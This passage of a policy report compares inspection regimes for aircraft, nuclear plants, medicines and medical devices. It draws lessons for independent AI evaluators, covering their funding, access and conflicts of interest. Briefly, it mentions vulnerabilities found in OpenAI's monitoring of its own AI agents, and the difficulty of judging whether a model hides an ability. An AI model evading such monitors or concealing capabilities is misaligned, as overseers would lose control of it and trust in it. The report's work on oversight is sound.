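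Boeing's concealment would have damaged an inspection by the FAA's own staff too. The strongest evidence is the decision on pilot training, which the FAA never delegated. Its own officials made that decision without learning how MCAS had changed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials about the system. Prosecutors charged only one, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

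The rules were also too weak. Boeing could lawfully withhold the simulator result. Because the MAX was a modification of a 1967 design, Boeing was also exempted from having to install a modern alerting system, which tells pilots which of several warnings to deal with first. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

Some failures were the FAA's own. Its training officials didn't know about the redesign even though its test pilots did, a problem that better communication inside the agency could have fixed. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. Taking work back from a manufacturer does little good if the regulator's managers give in to the same pressure.

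### What the 2020 act changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its clauses deal with the weaknesses that the MAX inquiries found in delegation.

The clause on selection took effect on 1 January 2022. A manufacturer still chooses its candidates, but the FAA must agree before anyone new joins a unit that approves designs. It can reject someone who is unqualified or too close to the programme they would judge. Boeing alone has about 1,500 unit members, so the check could become a formality.

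The act also restores some of the direct contact that the older designees had with the FAA. Neither the FAA nor the manufacturer may forbid unit members and FAA staff to talk to each other or ask each other for advice. At manufacturers of large aircraft, the FAA must assign its own specialists to advise the members who make findings and to monitor their work. A member worried about MCAS would now have someone at the FAA to call, but would still have to decide to do so.

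Another clause makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, including by harassing or threatening the member or assigning duties that conflict with that work. The supervisor can personally face a civil penalty, which is a stronger deterrent than a fine the company pays. Members must promptly report interference, first to an office within the company. The company then investigates and informs the FAA, so the employer is the first to judge a complaint about its own managers.

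The act extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, who can now complain to the Labor Department if their employer punishes them for reporting a safety violation. This protects unit members and the engineers they work with, who may know more about a particular fault.

Congress also limited what the FAA may delegate. Except for routine tasks, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on a feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. On the MAX, this would have meant examining the four-second assumption. The act's duty to disclose safety-critical information should also bring a result like the 2012 simulator test to the FAA's attention.

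The act did not change who pays unit members. The manufacturer still sets their salaries, decides on their promotions and can lay them off.

### The door plug and the expert panel

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it without the bolts. They had not recorded the opening, as required, so no quality inspector knew to check the plug.

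In 2025 the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision in the factory. It also said the FAA's surveillance had not dealt effectively with Boeing's repeated failures to keep such records.

The FAA itself had cleared this aircraft to fly, having taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, so the accident was not another failure of delegated inspection. An inspector who looks at a finished aircraft cannot see bolts behind a cabin wall and relies on the factory's records to show what needs checking. After the accident, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, which put more pressure on Boeing than the fines it had paid before.

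The following month, an expert panel required by the 2020 act published its review of Boeing's safety culture and ODA. The panel had begun work well before the accident and did not investigate it. It found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. The panel also found a disconnect between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

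The problem persisted. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA alleged that, in one incident, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to sign off on a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The member's refusal is encouraging, but the alleged pressure came more than a year and a half after the new rules on selection took effect.

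### Boeing's delegated authority in late 2026

Boeing kept its ODA throughout these events, and in 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. The FAA restricted one important part of it, the authority to issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft. The FAA took over this task for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternate weeks.

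In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, the FAA restored Boeing's authority to certify new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety* (2026) reported that this covered all new aircraft of both models. Because Boeing's unit members and FAA inspectors had worked in alternate weeks, the FAA could compare whether they found similar faults on similar aircraft.

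In October 2026 the FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. These requirements came from a compromise in Congress. The 2020 act would have required a modern crew-alerting system on the MAX 10 if the FAA did not approve the aircraft by the end of 2022. Congress waived this requirement, but required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false warnings, and required airlines to fit both to older MAX aircraft.

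### The case for delegation

Aircraft have become so complex that the people who understand a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. A regulator that refused to use them would need to hire thousands of engineers, often from the same companies, and keep their knowledge up to date. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

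That is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but few of the FAA's critics wanted that. The international panel asked for more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas. The office overseeing Boeing could have doubled its number of engineers by hiring 24 people. But money alone would not have been enough, since the panel also worried that some of the existing engineers had little experience.

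Defenders of delegation can also point to an excellent safety record. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Elwell said in May 2019 that US airlines had had one fatality in ten years and 90 million flights. That period ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but the collision was unrelated to delegated design approval.

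This record shows that air travel can be very safe with heavy delegation, but not that delegation made it safer, because training, maintenance, air traffic control and engines improved over the same years. It also covers only US airlines, so it excludes the 346 people killed in the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, which involved an aircraft model that the FAA had approved.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors objected to a plan to rely more on audits after approval. They argued that such audits would probably miss unsafe features, and that many aircraft would already be carrying passengers by the time anyone found one. The unions had jobs to protect, but the MAX soon supported their argument. It is better for the regulator's engineers to examine a few critical features early than to audit many routine findings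 later. But they need an accurate description of the design from the manufacturer to choose the right features, and Boeing did not give them one for MCAS.

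## Inspectors in nuclear power, medicines and medical devices

The FAA's engineers knew the 737 MAX largely through documents that Boeing had prepared. Some other industries give government inspectors much more direct access to the evidence. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes. Government bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking a company's claims was costly or required sensitive information. The study did not measure which regimes worked best.

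### Inspectors based at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed staff, called resident inspectors, at nuclear power plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two, and there were about 150 nationwide in 2022, according to the NRC. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch repairs and tests, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Plant employees can bring safety concerns directly to them.

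Federal rules, as they appeared on FindLaw in January 2025, require a plant's owner to let the NRC inspect its records, premises and activities. The owner must also provide a free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector. Resident inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and followed the security and radiation rules. Employees and contractors may not tell anyone at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

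This access is close to the "employee-like access" that AI developers promised in September 2026, except that a nuclear company cannot narrow it. When the NRC proposed the rule, one commenter objected that it allowed searches without a warrant. The NRC replied that companies with a licence or permit had already consented to lawful inspection. It also rejected a restriction meant to protect trade secrets, because the law already requires federal employees to keep such secrets confidential.

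An inspector who spends years at one plant may come to see its managers as colleagues. The NRC therefore limits resident inspectors to seven years at a plant. It also discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, which can be awkward because residents usually live nearby. Residents must disclose any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. Staff in listed regulatory posts, their spouses and their minor children may not own securities in nuclear companies named on an annual list, according to the NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions*. Under NRC guidance, an inspector's impartiality is also in question if the inspector's brother is an officer of the company or the inspector worked there within the past year.

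The nuclear industry pays for most of this. Congress requires the NRC to recover roughly its whole budget from fees, apart from certain excluded activities. The amount to be recovered for fiscal year 2026 is about $818.8 million, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). About $188.2 million comes from fees for specific work such as inspections and licence reviews, and the rest from annual fees. The hourly rate is $337, and the NRC expects an employee to spend 1,481 hours a year on direct work. Two inspectors billed for all those hours would cost a plant about $1 million a year.

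As with EASA's fees, a single company cannot bargain over the rate, but the industry as a whole can press Congress and the White House for a cheaper regulator.

### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

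The corrosion had gone on for at least four years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's audit office, GAO, the inspectors knew about every sign of leakage. The unexplained leak rate had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. Boric acid kept coating the air coolers, which workers had to clean 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Rust had collected in the filters of the radiation monitors.

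A plant official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time, because he would have assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The company recorded that it had cleaned the lid, but it had not finished doing so.

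The resident inspectors had the access they needed but did not know what the signs meant. The leak was also well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, but tests had shown that leaking boric acid could dissolve about four inches of steel a year even at leak rates too small to measure directly. Some NRC staff knew of those tests, but the results were not widely known within the agency, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC had accepted the industry's view of the cracking without independently checking several key assumptions.

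The NRC rated the company, FirstEnergy, a good performer throughout these years, so Davis-Besse received fewer inspections and less discussion at regional meetings. The post of senior project engineer for the plant was vacant for long periods, and the regional office was busy with plants it considered worse. In 2000 the NRC also stopped its inspectors from including minor issues in their reports, so the leak, which counted as minor, no longer appeared in them.

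The NRC then hesitated to use its power to shut the plant. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at another plant, it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. GAO found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate was above the level of risk the agency generally accepted. In its 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after it caught control room staff asleep on duty.

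The NRC objected that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the NRC must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. This reliance is a real difficulty, but the resident inspectors were there partly to reduce it. FirstEnergy later paid more than $5 million in NRC fines and $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the agency gave inspectors more training in spotting corrosion and leaks, and reorganised how it shares lessons from other plants.

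### The cuts of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC voted to reduce its routine inspections. Together with earlier savings and changes to security inspections, the decision cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections used a lot of staff time and found very little.

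Some of the cuts affect the kind of inspection that might have caught the problem at Davis-Besse. One team inspection examines whether a company finds and corrects its own faults, which FirstEnergy did badly. This area of inspection has produced more findings than any other. A team of two will now visit every three years, instead of a team of four every two years, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspectors will also record fewer findings of very low safety significance. The NRC's staff can make most future changes to the programme without a vote by the commissioners.

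The safety record is a reasonable basis for dropping inspections that find nothing, but Davis-Besse also had a clean record, partly because nobody was looking closely. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees asked the NRC what results would make it restore a requirement it had dropped.

### How the FDA reviews a new medicine

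A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company runs and pays for the trials. It must send the FDA its plan before it gives an experimental drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The FDA can also stop a trial already under way if the volunteers face an unreasonable risk.

After the trials, the company submits the results, usually with data on individual patients. The FDA's statisticians can then repeat the company's analysis and run others, so the agency does not have to rely on the analysis the company chose. The FDA may ask a committee of outside experts for advice, but it makes the decision itself.

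FDA inspectors may also visit the factory and the hospitals or clinics that ran the trials. Refusing them is an offence. Since 2012 the law has also treated a medicine as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if its factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection. But the agency visits few trial sites. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated in *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007) that the agency had inspected about 1% of them between 2000 and 2005. For the rest, it relied on the company's monitoring and on signs of problems in the data.

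### Whether fees and deadlines made medicines less safe

In the early 1990s the FDA often took two years or more to review a drug, and patients with AIDS and other serious diseases protested the delay. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews, and the FDA promised to work faster. It now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods begin after a 60-day initial check.

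The FDA's fee for a drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and industry fees pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human medicines. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it has no other agency to go to for US approval. The industry has more influence as a group, because it negotiates the FDA's performance goals with the agency every five years, before Congress renews the fees. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose many of its reviewers.

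The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10% in the eight years before the fees began to 3.47% in the eight years after. So few drugs were withdrawn that the difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA review deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later, or to need a severe new warning, than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff found errors in the data and disputed the result. The researchers corrected the errors and stood by their conclusion.

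Downing and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*. Of 222 new drugs, 71 were later withdrawn or received a severe new warning or an official safety alert. These problems were nearly twice as common among drugs approved close to the deadline. They were less common among drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, so a fast review is not dangerous in itself.

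One explanation is that reviewers settle doubts too quickly as a deadline approaches. Another is that drugs with difficult safety questions take longest to review, so they would cluster near any deadline. The studies cannot fully separate the two explanations. They give some reason to worry about deadlines, but much less reason to think that the fees themselves bought approvals.

Slow reviews also cause deaths. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn was about 56,000 years of life.

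The painkiller Vioxx exposed a different weakness, the FDA's limited power over a drug after approval. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and a large trial soon suggested that it raised the risk of heart attacks. The agency had to negotiate the wording of warnings with the manufacturer, Merck, and the label did not change until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order new safety studies and label changes after approval.

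### Private certifiers for medical devices

In the European Union, a private company usually decides whether a higher-risk medical device may go on sale. These companies are called notified bodies because national governments designate them and notify the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays its fees. The notified body examines the technical documents and audits the factory's quality system. If it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies.

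Notified bodies let governments use specialists without employing them all. But a notified body known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the same flaws as one that had been recalled, and found a notified body willing to approve it.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. In 1997 it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but it filled most of its implants with a much cheaper industrial silicone.

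TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of it before the auditors came. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. The French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in 2013.

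PIP deliberately deceived its auditor, so the failure cannot be blamed entirely on who paid. A government inspector who gave the same notice and looked at the same documents could also have missed the fraud. But TÜV Rheinland had the legal power to arrive unannounced and did not use it. A certifier that a manufacturer can replace has little reason to make such visits when the law does not require them.

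### The lawsuits against TÜV Rheinland

With PIP bankrupt, many women sued TÜV Rheinland. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required of the auditor.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. National law would determine whether patients could claim damages. In June 2017, the German court rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason for suspicion.

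The weakness in this reasoning is that an auditor who looks at very little will seldom find anything suspicious, and so will seldom have to look further. French courts disagreed with each other for years, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

### Audits without warning

The European Commission responded to the scandal in September 2013, before the court cases had ended. It recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. It said auditors should test a sample of the products and compare the amount of raw material the factory had bought with the number of devices it had made, a comparison that could have exposed PIP. It also recommended that contracts let the notified body end the agreement if the manufacturer stopped allowing unannounced visits.

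The recommendation was not binding. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory but requires only one every five years. The notified body must keep the timetable secret from the manufacturer and can also visit suppliers. As a rule, a lead auditor may not work on the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, but it may not apply to two at once for the same assessment and must tell a new one about any earlier refusal.

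FDA inspectors usually arrive at American drug factories without notice, but for years they commonly gave foreign factories weeks to prepare. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. Surprise visits make it harder to hide evidence, but inspectors still have to recognise it, which the resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant failed to do.

| | US nuclear plants | US medicines | EU medical devices (higher-risk) |
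|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | NRC staff, including at least two residents per plant | FDA staff | A private notified body |
| Who chooses the inspector | The NRC | The FDA | The manufacturer |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry, through fees set by rule | Companies pay about two-thirds through fees, taxpayers the rest | The manufacturer, by contract |
| What inspectors may enter and see | Records, premises and activities, without warning | Trial data, trial sites and factories | Technical documents, factories and suppliers, with a surprise audit at least every five years |
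| What they can stop | The NRC can shut a plant; residents report to it | The FDA can halt trials, and refuse or withdraw approval | The notified body can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate; national authorities can take a device off the market |
| Main weakness | Residents may not recognise what they see | The FDA visits few trial sites and works to deadlines | The manufacturer can take its business elsewhere |

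## Who pays the inspector and who chooses one

A medical device manufacturer in the EU can replace a notified body that it finds too strict, and Boeing decides the pay and promotions of the employees who inspect its aircraft for the FAA. Both kinds of inspector have something to lose by reporting a fault. A simple formula helps show how strong the pressure to stay silent is and which reforms would weaken it.

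### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an inspector finds a serious fault in a model and can either report it fully or play it down. Let r_l be the chance that the developer rehires the inspector after a lenient report, r_s the chance after a strict one, and V the value of the future work. Let q be the chance that somebody later exposes the lenient report, in which case the inspector loses L through fines, lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

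On average, a lenient report is worth r_l·V − q·L to the inspector, and a strict one is worth r_s·V. Leniency therefore pays when

(r_l − r_s)·V > q·L

In an invented example, an inspector has a 90% chance of being rehired after a lenient report and a 60% chance after a strict one, and the future work is worth $3 million. Leniency then gains the inspector $900,000 on average. If the chance of being exposed is 5%, the resulting loss must exceed $18 million to deter leniency. Many small evaluators do not have $18 million, so a court could not collect that much from them.

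If a regulator assigns inspectors at random, the report doesn't affect who gets the next job. The two chances are then equal and the left side is zero, so even a small risk of punishment makes an inspector worse off for being lenient.

Even a randomly assigned inspector on a flat fee can save money by skipping tests. If careful work costs an extra $200,000 and the chance of exposure is still 5%, the loss from being caught must exceed $4 million to deter skimping. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% lowers that threshold to $1 million. So a system of assigned inspectors also needs someone to check their work.

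### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, most of which made textiles. Since 1996, the state had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit to its pollution control board. The factories hired and paid the auditors themselves.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. This happened under rules that looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

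Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the board at 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the factories at random to stay under the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
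- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

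Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously good. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

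| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, but some false reporting remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore does not fully explain the improvement. Better incentives changed what auditors reported, at least in Gujarat, even though some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

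About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of that difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution.

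The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The board's choice of penalties probably explains this. The board threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed the behaviour of factories that were likely to be penalised, so an AI inspector whose findings lead to no penalty should expect to have less effect on developers.

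Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them as a package and had too few factories to test them separately. The pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else could have caused the jump. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. With central pay but no random assignment, for example, factories could still shop for a lenient auditor.

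According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, in 2012 the board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, and the changes took effect in January 2015.

The old system in Gujarat was unusually bad, so similar reforms might achieve less where auditors are more honest. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a model's behaviour. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two competent teams can reach different conclusions about whether a model is hiding an ability. Back-checks of AI evaluations would therefore work better on tests that another team can repeat exactly than on judgements.

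### Enron's auditor and the reforms that followed

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from its work on the company. Andersen employees later destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

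Andersen had about 85,000 employees and a reputation built over almost 90 years, so it had a great deal to lose. It was still lenient with Enron, perhaps partly because the Houston partners who gained from keeping Enron happy would bear only a small share of the loss. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if the team assigned to one developer depends on that developer for its work.

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Listed companies pay for most of its work through a compulsory fee. The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors. The partner in charge of an audit must now change every five years. If someone from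 the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or head of finance, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year.

The client still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

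Later evidence suggests that inspecting auditors helps. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms and others did not. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this is what one would expect if a higher chance of exposure makes auditors stricter.

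The reforms have not made audits reliably good, though. PCAOB staff found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The PCAOB deliberately reviews many risky audits, and a poorly supported audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, those rates are high for a profession that has been inspected for two decades.

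### What AI evaluators depend on

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. This fits some evaluators, but their financial arrangements vary a lot.

#### METR's funding and access

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its money comes mostly from foundations and individual donors, with some from UK AISI and a small contract with the European Commission's AI Office. METR reported in its *Updates* that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

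METR does accept "significant" free use of developers' models. This is valuable because running a frontier model on many long tasks is expensive, but METR could probably now afford to pay for much of it. Its more serious dependence is on being invited back, because it cannot buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees to sell. V in the formula can include things other than money, and for METR much of it is the chance to study the next model.

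In its account of how it produced its February to March 2026 risk report, METR says that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced how it designed the process. For example, it offered the participating companies a "silent exit". METR also says that the published report left out some interesting details that supported its main claims, without marking each omission. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval.

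METR has become more independent over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to disclose findings from its early work on GPT-4 and Claude to anyone outside the developers, and that nobody should consider those models audited. By the time of GPT-5, METR could publish a detailed report after OpenAI had reviewed it. Sato, who works at METR, says that the redactions included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of the assurance checklist, and that they did not affect the conclusions.

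Developers also seem to tolerate criticism from METR. Three months after METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, METR staff were working inside the company. In October, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and the following month OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

However, a developer that dropped METR after a bad report would attract attention because METR is well known, whereas an unknown new evaluator could lose its access without anyone noticing. Outsiders also cannot see all of METR's relationship with a developer. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and that the policy covers its funding and its relationships with developers as well as unreleased models. METR needs such rules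 to get access, but they make it harder to know whether a developer has ever put pressure on it.

#### Fees and contract terms

Apollo Research takes the opposite view of payment in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo says that evaluators should be fairly paid, and that it generally asks for a market rate until the field has developed something better. It does not accept fees that depend on the result, or other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes employees from work on any company in which they have a financial interest.

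These are sensible rules. The ban on other grants deals with the problem of Andersen's consulting income. But a ban on fees that depend on the result protects only the inspector's fee for the current job. A developer can pay in full for a harsh report and hire someone else next time, so the rehiring terms in the formula don't change. OpenAI's promise never to make payment depend on results has the same limit.

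Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the assessor may reuse its own work for research and education, but not commercially. It therefore could not freely sell what it had learned to an insurer or another customer, which also makes it harder to build a business that doesn't rely on developers. One excerpt lifts the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but AI changes so quickly that the findings would by then be mostly of historical interest.

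#### Shared donors, equity and former colleagues

An inspector funded by charity does not need fees from developers, but its donors can have ties to developers. METR's supporters include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn has long been a public advocate of AI safety, and this investment does not mean he influences METR's findings. But readers should know when someone who supports an inspector may also own part of the company it inspects.

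A few donors can also shape how the whole field measures risk. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, reports that the UK and US government institutes used benchmarks it had paid for when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who publicly disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, later joined Anthropic. Anyone could examine the benchmarks, so the connection is not a strong reason to doubt those results. The greater danger is that evaluators with the same donors may overlook the same risks.

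Equity is a simpler problem. A former employee who still owns shares in a developer could lose a lot of money if a bad report delayed a release. Apollo's recusal rule deals with this for individual evaluators, and METR says it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. A regulator could go further and require inspectors to sell their shares, as the NRC does with shares in nuclear companies. Shares in a private company are harder to sell, though, so some people would have to avoid inspecting their former employer for years.

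Many evaluators once worked for developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, as did Jade Leung, who became UK AISI's chief technology officer. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that former OpenAI staff also founded AVERI. These people know where to look for problems, and some left because they were worried about what they had seen. The stronger worry is that an inspector who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be agreeable now, even if their current employer takes no money from developers. METR reduces this temptation by offering base salaries that it calls "competitive with top AI labs" (*Careers*), but it cannot offer shares that might make someone rich.

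#### The AEF-1 standard

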